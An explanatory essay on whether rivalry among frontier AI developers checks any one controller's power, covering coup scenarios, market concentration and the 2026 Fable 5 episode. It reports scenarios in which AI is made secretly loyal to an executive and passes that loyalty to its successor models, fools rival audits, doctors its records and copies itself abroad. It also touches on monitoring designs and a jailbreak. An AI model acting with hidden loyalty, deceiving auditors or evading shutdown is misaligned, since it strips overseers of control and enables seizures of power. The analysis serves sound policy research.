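# Competition among frontier AI developers as a check on any single controller

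## What does it mean to call competition among AI developers a check on power?

A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models at or close to the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Few organizations can afford to do this. In December 2026, most lists would start with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind). They would then include xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket maker SpaceX), Meta, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of these companies are closer to the frontier than others.

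Frontier AI developers compete for customers, researchers and chips, and people who worry about the political effects of advanced AI sometimes find that reassuring. They reason that if several organizations have systems of similar strength, none of them can use AI to take control of everyone else, and neither can a politician or executive acting through one of them, because the others would notice, refuse to go along, or fight back.

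Competition among AI developers may be what political writers call a check, which is something that lets others detect, refuse, resist or reverse an actor's attempt to gain control. Power is unchecked when no other actor or institution can effectively refuse, resist or reverse it. A controller who treats everyone well therefore still has unchecked power if nobody could stop them from starting to treat people badly. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set a stricter standard for the outcome they fear most. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to get what one wants even when others resist. For an extreme case, they require that AI help a few actors acquire such power, that those actors use it to severely disempower most people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it.

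### Why obedient AI would make its controller powerful

Rulers have always needed other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to produce things. All of these people can check a ruler's power by refusing, as when an officer will not fire on a crowd or a tax office stops collecting. Company heads have similarly depended on boards and senior staff. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs something of that size has to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable.

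If AI can do the work of those people and reliably does what its controller tells it to do, the controller no longer needs to persuade them. Forethought describes three forms this could take. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that openly put the leader's orders first. A company chief could build systems with a hidden loyalty. After replacing the engineers with obedient AI, the chief would order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually an army would buy one of them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. They may need little force, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions once the plotters had kept other units from intervening.

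Much AI safety research aims to make systems reliably do what people intend. Success would remove the danger of systems acting against those intentions, but not the danger of someone using them to seize power, because a system that faithfully serves one person is exactly what that person would want for a coup. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI that follows any instruction to "a country of mercenaries", and he lists the seizure of power by a dictator or a rogue company separately from the risk that AI systems act on goals of their own.

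The scenarios Forethought describes would not happen automatically. It expects real pressure on developers to make AI follow the law and ethical norms as well as its owner's orders, especially in armies and governments. Forethought also wrote in April 2025 that the scenarios required AI far more capable than what then existed. AI has become much more capable since, but armies and ministries still depend on people, and the argument is about what happens if that changes.

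### Low prices do not prevent a coup

People praise competition for different reasons. Economists usually worry that a seller without rivals will charge more and serve its customers worse. A broader worry is dominance, where one company outgrows the others until they depend on it or disappear. A check on power is meant to prevent a different outcome, in which one person or a small group comes to rule a country.

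Developers can compete in a market without checking anyone's power. In an invented example, three developers each hold a third of the market and sell equally good models at close to cost. The president orders an automated security force and asks for systems that obey the presidency, with only a light check on whether an order is legal. All three companies bid, because any company that refuses will lose the sale to the other two. Two years later, prices are still low, no company dominates, and all three are competing for the maintenance contract. But the president has cancelled an election and rules as a dictator, using the force to hold the streets.

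Rivalry can even be a reason to concentrate power. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with competitors in America and China only months behind. The race is so close that the US government fears China will overtake the United States, and it puts all American AI development under one council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats, provides the council's security systems and AI advisers, and gradually gains control over what the other members see.

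Market power can also exist without political control, since a monopolist can overcharge its customers for decades without ruling anybody. Prices and market shares are therefore weak evidence of political control without an argument connecting them. Forethought sees some connection, arguing that a single frontier project would make a coup significantly more likely but that the risk would remain serious even with several similarly capable companies.

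### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument that rivalry prevents unchecked power needs all of the following.

1. Several developers stay close to one another in capability.
2. They are independent of one another.
3. Each has a motive to resist a bid for control.
4. Each has the means to resist it.

If these premises hold, anyone who tries to take control through one developer will face others that are strong enough, free enough and willing enough to stop the attempt. The premises are slightly stronger than the conclusion requires, because one such rival might be enough, but that rival must have all three qualities. Competition provides no check if one company is nearly as capable as the leading developer, another is beyond the government's reach, and a third opposes the would-be ruler, but no company has all three qualities and the companies cannot pool them.

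Two of the difficulties threaten the condition that developers stay close in capability. Market concentration could leave too few developers near the front. One developer could also get so far ahead that the others, though still in business, could no longer check its power, most obviously if its AI began to improve itself faster than rivals could match.

Independence is the degree to which one developer can keep operating and deciding when another fails, is coerced or turns hostile. Separate names and owners do not guarantee much of it. Two companies that run their models in the same rented data center may both stop if the landlord cuts the power. Shared suppliers therefore threaten independence. So does state compulsion, because a government that can give orders to every developer in its territory can replace many decisions with one. Nationalization goes further by merging the developers,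 which removes closeness as well as independence because there are no longer several developers to compare.

The premise about motive is weaker than it looks, because a company can want to beat its rivals without wanting to keep everyone from gaining control. It may hope to be the one in charge, or may prefer a good place beside the winner to a damaging fight. Shared investors could weaken the motive to compete, because an owner with stakes in several developers gains less from a contest between them. So could agreements to stop competing, whether the companies reach them openly or each simply expects the others to hold back. However, 80,000 Hours observes that extreme concentration would harm almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today and would lose out to a rival. That gives them a strong reason to resist once the threat is visible. The three sellers in the invented case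 had the same reason, but they faced the loss of a contract immediately, while the coup was still two years away.

A developer may also see the danger and want to stop it but lack the means. Resistance takes evidence, money and somewhere to take a complaint, which for a company is usually a court, regulator or legislature. Political capture therefore belongs under means, because a developer that has captured the regulator has also deprived its rivals of a place to appeal. State compulsion does similar damage when the government itself is seeking control, because the institution that should protect a company that refuses is then punishing it.

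### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the present set of companies, and it was part of the reason two of them were founded. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence released through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would use AI to empower individuals, a "distributed version of the future" that seemed safest to him. He also proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to apply the technology whenever the answer was not obvious, and Musk agreed to both proposals.

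Musk described the same motive in court in April 2026. He testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "There was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He was suing OpenAI when he testified, but he had expressed the same concern in emails in 2016. That February he complained that DeepMind, Google's laboratory, had a philosophy of one mind ruling the world. In April he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

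Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote the passage whose premises are closest to the argument's. In March 2016 he drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker, who had asked whether OpenAI thought that putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against a malicious owner. If there were many agents with about the same capabilities, Brockman wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he did not claim to have all the answers. His answer includes the premise that the agents are close in capability, but it doesn't mention independence, motive or means. He was also thinking of AI as an extension of many individual people's wills, which is very different from a handful of companies watching each other.

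The founders had already begun to retreat from that wider version. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to the founders that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help an unscrupulous actor with enough hardware. It would therefore make sense, he wrote, to share less as the technology got closer. Musk agreed. Without open sharing, the counterweight to Google is one more organization, which raises the question of who controls it.

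A dispute over who would control OpenAI nearly broke it up in 2017. The founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars, and therefore a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to control it at the start, though he wrote that this would change quickly and that he expected about a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of sixteen. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) They reminded Musk of his own fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Musk had apparently assured them that their freedom to leave was their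 greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual and they would be replaceable.

Musk broke off the talks and left OpenAI's board the following February. The 2017 letter is good evidence that the founders took the danger of one person having control seriously, and also that someone can sincerely fear a rival's control while seeking a great deal of his own. The letter came to light through Musk's lawsuit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI (2024) also published it, in a selection of messages that supports the company's side of the case. Altman repeated the principle in May 2026, testifying that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest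 and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims that month without ruling on their merits, so the verdict did not settle whose version of the founding is right.

Anthropic fits the pattern less well. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded it after Dario Amodei left in December 2020. In an account quoted by Contrary Research, Amodei says the group trusted one another and believed that more computing power would keep improving AI but would not by itself give it good values. He does not mention preventing rule by one person. If anything, the founders saw rivalry as a hazard. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that they initially kept their chatbot Claude from the public because they feared starting a race.

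Anthropic's later structure does reflect concern about who controls the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can generally elect a majority of the board. It also describes a company organized by the seven founders that has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

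Musk started xAI in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI. His old emails make it plausible to read xAI as his second attempt at a counterweight, this time against OpenAI, which was the first. But his testimony about the missing counterbalance concerned Google in 2015, and by the time of the trial his stated objection to OpenAI was mostly that it had turned a charity into a business. He told the court that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

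## How could rivals stop one developer from taking control?

Brockman said in 2016 that agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but he did not explain what they would do. Customers could leave the developer for a rival. Commercial pressure could make the developer sell its best models, so that everyone else kept pace. Rivals could expose what it was doing. They would also hold much of the money, chips and staff it needed, and their models could help defend against an attack.

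Much of this happens without anyone at a rival company thinking about coups, because customers leave bad suppliers and companies sell things for ordinary reasons. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that such checks are hard to cancel, because they depend on companies' need to survive competition rather than on a policy that somebody can reverse.

### Customers can leave

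Suppose a tax office finds that its AI supplier's chief executive has been reading taxpayers' files. If another company sells a suitable model, the office can switch to it, and the executive loses access to the files and the income from the contract. Fear of that loss may be enough to deter him. But the office has to know about the spying, the other model has to be good enough, and the office has to switch before the executive can do serious damage.

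Companies often cannot switch AI models quickly. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a working application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. Many companies do use several suppliers. A chart in Messer (2026), *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rising from 68% to 81%. However, a company that uses three models for three different jobs may not be able to move any of those jobs to another model quickly.

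In June 2026 Anthropic's newest models went offline in one evening and stayed offline for 19 days. Customers who needed more than a month to switch to a rival would not have finished before the models came back.

Letting customers switch developers also doesn't protect the public from a customer like the president in the earlier hypothetical, who could take his order to another one. The Pentagon's change of supplier in 2026 is relevant for this reason.

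### Developers have to sell what they build

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if everyone had AI that was good at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. They worry about exclusive access to these abilities and describe two ways it could come about.

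A large gap in capability between projects could make it harder for rivals to stop one developer from taking control. Only a few developers reach the frontier, and they are unlikely to share everything they have. They have a good safety reason to withhold advanced hacking and military research abilities. They also release less dangerous abilities late, because they use new models internally for months before selling them. If AI were speeding up AI research, a few months could be an enormous gap.

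A gap in access can also open within a project. A company may restrict its strongest models even among its own employees, while the chief executive demands unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal risk. Many researchers currently need those models for their work. Once AI can do the research, the company can replace those researchers, and perhaps only a few senior people will still have access.

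Competition makes it harder for one developer to keep a lead by withholding its models. A developer that withholds a model for a year earns nothing from it while its rivals take the customers, so it has a strong incentive to sell. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can then buy much the same legal analysis and strategic advice as the developer's chief executive has. This helps them resist an attempt to take control even if they had no warning of it, because they are less far behind when it begins.

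Anthropic's Mythos model is a partial test of whether competition stops developers from hoarding their best models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that in April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for public release. It gave the model to 12 launch partners, then to about 40 more companies. On June 9 it launched Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against cyberattacks. The two-month delay was short, which fits the idea that competition pushes developers to release their models. But Anthropic tried to keep the hacking ability behind the safeguards, and a plotter would want that ability most. OpenAI also vets organizations before giving them models with fewer guardrails, according to MarketScale. Both companies may be right to restrict access, but it means that commercial pressure to release is weakest for the abilities most useful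 in a coup.

A developer can also profit from a model without selling access to it. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, a company uses its AI to run its own factories and robots, and becomes so rich and well equipped that it can overpower the government when officials try to break it up. Customers who rent a model can lose access whenever the developer chooses, perhaps just when they need it.

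### Rivals can find a problem and report it

Other developers know how to test a model, and they may gain customers if they find a fault in a competitor's. Forethought's 2024 note therefore counts them among the few organizations with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. To do so, a rival has to get access to the system, find the fault, show that it is serious, and persuade somebody with the power to act.

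Something close to this happened in the week Anthropic launched Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). They wrote that it gave users information that could help in a cyberattack, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

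Within a week of a frontier model's launch, outsiders had found a fault in it and the government had forced it off the market. It is less clear whether the outsiders were right. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's findings, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. An administration official answered that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic added safeguards and the government lifted the controls. Global access had returned by July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

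The speed of this check is encouraging, but one this fast can also stop an innocent company, and a competitor has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The test was also easy because Amazon examined a product on open sale. Someone plotting to take control would hide a model's loyalty to them as carefully as possible, perhaps in a model that no outsider could use.

A rival's ability to detect a takeover attempt may depend on how far behind the leader it is. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a detailed scenario by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of AI. In it, the leading company is three to six months ahead, and its chief executive has secretly made its AI loyal to himself. Suspicious rival executives get permission to audit the leader's AI with their own. The leader's AI is stronger, and it recognizes the tests and fools them. Officials dismiss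 the rivals' remaining doubts as conspiracy thinking and envy.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two rivals begin the year only a month behind the leader. The danger this time is an AI with its own goals, but a rival's model again examines it. The suspect system has doctored its records, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts it down anyway, but a copy has already reached China. Both stories are invented, and the government is more competent in the second, so the smaller gap cannot fully explain the better outcome. Still, it is hard to see how an auditor could rely on tools much weaker than the system it is examining.

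### Rivals hold resources and can help with defense

Competition constrains a developer that is plotting to take control, even if nobody suspects it. If the developer has a quarter of the industry's computing power, it can run only about a quarter of the AI workers. Its rivals have money for lawyers and lobbyists, and an employee who refuses an order can leave to work for a rival.

However, the rivals' combined share of chips can overstate their ability to stop a leader. If the leader has 40% of the chips and three rivals have 20% each, the rivals have more in total, but each alone faces an opponent twice its size. A plotter may not need to match their combined strength, just as some past coups needed only a few battalions. Computing power may also become concentrated in fewer companies. The economist Anton Korinek describes fierce competition among the leading developers but also economies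 of scale that could concentrate the industry. In the AI Futures Project's story of the secretive chief executive, he and his AI persuade the government to hand him his rivals' computing power, supposedly to stay ahead of China.

Resistance may also depend on securing software. If a plotter uses the leading model to search bank, ministry and army networks for weaknesses, defenders can use a rival's model to find and repair the same weaknesses. The rival's model must be nearly as good, and the defenders must start early enough to finish the repairs before the attack.

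Anthropic used this reasoning in Project Glasswing, the program through which it shared Mythos. Partners including Amazon and Microsoft were to find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers discovered them. But the partners were relying on the leader's own model. If Anthropic cut them off, they would keep their repairs but have no help with the next set of flaws. Defending against the leader requires a model that the leader can neither tamper with nor switch off.

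Spreading such models has a downside. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that many organizations together test AI more thoroughly than one would, but warns that wide access to advanced hacking and biotechnology could give more people the means to launch catastrophic attacks.

### One supplier or four

Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI with systems from several independent projects, so that a developer that has corrupted its own systems controls too few to stage a coup.

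Suppose a government has 1,000 armed robots guarding its capital, all piloted by one company's model. The same model carries messages between officers and checks the robots for tampering. The company's chief executive has secretly made the model loyal to him, and when he orders the robots to seal off the legislature, they all obey. The tampering check finds nothing because it runs on the corrupted model, and officers who ask what is happening get reassuring answers. The government could switch to a rival's model, but that would take weeks.

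Now suppose that four companies each operate 250 robots, and that another company's software monitors each company's robots. Only 250 robots obey the chief executive. The monitoring software raises the alarm, and accurate messages still get through. Officers can use a hard-coded off switch, which Forethought also recommends, or order the other 750 robots to protect the building. The rival companies do not have to act at the time, because they have already delivered systems that work.

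The arrangement can still fail. If all 250 corrupted robots happen to guard the legislature, the others may arrive too late, so the government should mix suppliers at every site. If all four companies used the plotter's model to write their control software, all 1,000 robots could be secretly loyal to him. Forethought similarly wants different projects to supply the AI that designs military systems as well as the AI that pilots them.

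A buyer can also end up relying on one supplier again without deciding to. In another of Forethought's cases, an army has several AI advisers, but most people use the best one. The plotters hack it, and it tells everyone at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already happened.

Using four suppliers instead of one also raises the chance that at least one is corrupt. If each independently had a 10% chance of hiding a loyalty in its robots, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 34%. The government would face this problem more often, but it would keep most of its robots when it did.

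### A rival might prefer to join

The chief executive could offer the other three suppliers a deal before he acts. Suppose a company that resists is worth 100 to its owners if the coup fails and nothing if it succeeds, while a company that cooperates is worth 60 either way. A company that cares only about its own value will resist only if it thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of failing.

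The chance that the coup fails depends mostly on what the other suppliers do. If they resist, that chance might be 80%, so a supplier does better to resist too. If they join, it might be only 20%, so joining is better. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Forethought observes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, and the chief executive's best move would be to convince each supplier that the others had already agreed. Resisting is also expensive for the company that does it, while everyone shares the benefit.

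Some companies own stakes in their rivals and would share in the gains if one of those rivals took control. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14%, Amazon's at between 15% and 20%, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%. A stake does not always keep an investor quiet. According to GeekWire, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more when Jassy took his concerns to the government. But Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected his comments to lead to export controls, so the episode is weak evidence that an investor would knowingly sacrifice its investment.

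A better reason for the suppliers to refuse is that the offer may be worthless. As Forethought points out, a ruler with enough capable AI could replace even his closest allies. If the suppliers see only an even chance that he will keep his word, the deal is worth 30 to them instead of 60, and they should resist whenever the coup has more than a 30% chance of failing.

Rival developers can refuse to cooperate with a takeover only if they know about it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive plans the takeover with a model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He gets the permissions he lacks from a few submissive employees by telling them he is secretly investigating insider threats. Rival developers see nothing unusual because the company's products have not changed.

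Competition does little to stop this kind of concentration inside a company, and may make it worse, since a developer with close rivals has good commercial reasons to keep its newest models secret. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. The report proposed that they give this information to employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors, but it did not list rival developers among the recipients. The information would also cover who was using the models and with how much computing power.

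## How many frontier developers are there, and will the number fall?

A government that wants to buy robots from four independent suppliers needs four developers worth buying from. Whether there are that many in late 2026 depends on how it counts them.

If only companies whose models rank at the top in tests of coding, mathematics and general ability count as frontier developers, there are three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Including companies that are some months behind would add at least xAI and Moonshot AI, but scores decline gradually, so they provide no clear cutoff. 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese overview of American AI from August 2026, lists four giants: the top three and xAI. Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) names six companies that have released personal agents (assistants that shop, book and send messages for their owners) since the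 middle of the year, adding Meta and Microsoft to those four. But a company can sell an agent that runs on another company's model, so releasing one doesn't show that it develops frontier models.

Developers' revenues are hard to compare. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some of those channels, so the real gap is probably smaller. Google makes most of its money from advertising, which makes the revenue from its models difficult to separate out.

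Compute may matter most for resisting a takeover, but developers do not publish comparable figures. The companies that own the data centers are also often not the ones that train the models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as companies that control cloud infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so both could rank low on a list of owners.

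### About two and a half developers

Simply counting developers gives a company with half the market the same weight as one with a hundredth of it. Economists correct for this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of developers, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. If one of four equal firms grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the HHI rises to 5,200 and the effective number falls from 4 to 1.9, although all four are still in business.

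The best share data come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It covers what businesses pay to use models through an API, which lets a company's own software send work to a model. Anthropic has 55% of that spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Dividing 10,000 by the sum of the squared shares gives an effective number of about 2.5 developers, however the remaining 5% is divided. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, and the effective number was about 3.5, so it fell by about one even though none of the three left the market.

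Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to favor figures that put the company first, though the revenue reports also put Anthropic ahead. The survey behind Menlo's report is narrow too, covering nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

Other measures give very different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of visits to six chatbots on web and app, in which no rival of ChatGPT reached 10%. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that 162 businesses spread their choices of a main platform for building agents much more evenly, with 33% choosing OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic, the leader in API spending. The table shows ranges where a source leaves out the shares of smaller firms.

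| Yardstick | Source | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs, 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770–2,910 | about 3.5 |
| Business spending on model APIs, 2026 | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, 55% | 4,070–4,090 | about 2.5 |
| Visits to six chatbots, September 2026 | EconoTimes | ChatGPT, 81% | 6,600–6,900 | about 1.5 |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | Marshall | OpenAI, 33% | 1,790–2,420 | 4.1–5.6 |

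The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, under Merger Guidelines they issued in 2023 and kept when the administration changed in 2025. The HHI for API spending is more than twice that, and far above the 2,500 threshold in the previous guidelines, from 2010. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, although the companies can try to rebut this. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. If Anthropic bought a rival with 1% of API spending, the HHI would rise by 2 × 55 × 1 = 110 points, enough to trigger the presumption.

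These thresholds apply to mergers. They do not stop a developer from reaching 55%, or 95%, by selling a better product.

The HHI is also a poor guide to who could resist a takeover. Google has lost more than half of its share of API spending in a year, but it still has some of the strongest models and its own data centers. It could audit a suspect system or supply a quarter of an army's robots about as well as before. A falling share is more serious for a developer with no other business to fund its work, because it relies on customers' money to build its next model.

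### Why there may be room for only one

The concentration could be temporary, or it could result from the costs of the business. Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the first full case for the second view in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Water pipes are a familiar example, since a second set under the same street would cost a great deal and deliver the same water.

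The argument begins with the cost of training. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, and that cost was the same whether a thousand people used the model or a hundred million. Answering one more question cost very little. The average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users rises.

Suppose training costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $10. A developer with 100 million customers spends $110 on each of them, while a developer with 20 million spends $510. If the larger developer charges $150, it makes $40 per customer, and the smaller one loses $360 per customer if it matches that price. A newcomer would have to find tens of millions of customers quickly and cover its losses until then.

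In many industries a small firm can survive by serving a niche. Vipra and Korinek thought this would be harder in AI because of economies of scope, meaning that one company can serve several uses more cheaply than separate companies can. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a developer that already sells to travelers can start selling to programmers for little more than the cost of adapting its model.

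In the invented example, two developers that train similar models spend $20 billion on work that one could do for $10 billion. Vipra and Korinek accepted that a single producer would be efficient in this narrow sense, though it would also have great power over its customers. They added that companies already in the market had a head start, because a newcomer would need scarce chips and would have to hire some of its researchers away from the leaders, probably at higher pay. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

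Three years later, competition behind the frontier is intense. According to Menlo, the average price of using open-weight models fell by about two-thirds in a year, to $0.13 per million tokens (fragments of text), compared with roughly $0.70 for closed models. But the frontier is still small. The three developers at the top of the strict list are the same three that Vipra and Korinek described as the leading producers in 2023.

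But no monopoly has formed. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, and Anthropic has since overtaken it in spending by businesses. One reason may be that a frontier model is out of date within months, and its developer must then pay the fixed cost again, which gives rivals another chance to get ahead. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says the difficulty of building frontier models gives the leading laboratories a huge advantage, but no company's lead is permanent.

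The assumption that serving customers costs very little is also weaker than it was. An agent can keep using computing power for hours after its user stops working, and agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. If serving a customer in the example cost $500 instead of $10, the leader would spend $600 per customer and the smaller developer $1,000. The smaller developer would still spend more, but less than twice as much as the leader instead of nearly five times as much.

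### Is there enough money for several?

The industry can support several developers despite high fixed costs if customers spend enough. Suppose each developer must spend $50 billion a year on new models, and customers pay the industry $200 billion more than it costs to serve them. Four developers with equal shares could break even. But if that money were split according to today's API shares, Anthropic would get $110 billion, OpenAI $62 billion and Google $18 billion, so only Anthropic and OpenAI would cover their costs.

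Menlo estimates that the annual rate of business spending on using AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, from $33 billion to $177 billion. Vipra and Korinek cited an older estimate that the compute used to train large models doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. Compute is not the same as cost, but the comparison suggests that AI revenue can grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier, at least for a while.

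Menlo also calculates that every dollar spent on developing models this year is generating $1.70 of revenue, but that includes money that goes to other companies, such as makers of AI applications. 岳 reports that the three leading developers received $122.7 billion of the revenue, while the whole industry spent $102.5 billion on development. That is about $1.20 for each dollar spent, and the three still have to pay for running their models.

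OpenAI's finances are weaker. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, more than its revenue, though the loss shrank as a proportion of revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relays the judgment that the company is still far from profitable. Investors are covering the difference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock market debut. For now, the number of developers depends on investors' expectations as well as on what customers pay.

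### Mergers and new entrants

Mergers have so far changed who owns developers more than how many there are. xAI kept competing after it merged into SpaceX, now backed by income from rockets and satellites. SpaceX also bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. The chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a site where people share open-weight models. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether that deal could close off an important channel for distributing AI, and European regulators are raising similar concerns.

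These deals barely affect the HHI for models, because it rises only when competitors merge. They can still disadvantage rivals, since the owner of a coding tool can steer programmers toward its own model. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that developers might extend their power into the products built on top of their models. Regulators may not review such a deal. The European Union normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in sales within the EU, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million worldwide.

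New developers still appear. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that does not yet match the leading models. Both companies had enormous wealth to draw on, so they are weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same. Moonshot AI is a better example. Its Kimi models account for 61% of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, and Chinese models together account for 89%.

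But the amounts are small. Open-weight models' share of the tokens that American businesses use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. Their developers are gaining users but little of the money needed to build a frontier model.

Colville worries about a different obstacle, the difficulty of reaching users. He counts 29 Google products that connect to its AI assistant, including Android, Chrome and Gmail, and says Microsoft has 18. A personal agent that already works with someone's mail, calendar and payments is hard for a newcomer to displace, so he thinks the six companies selling agents could shrink to a few or even one. ChatGPT is a partial counterexample, since it won its large share of chatbot visits without the support of a phone operating system.

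### What a crash could do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to Fortune (2026), American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at the height of the early 1870s boom it accounted for nearly 5% of the country's output. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, with J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganizing bankrupt lines, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track.

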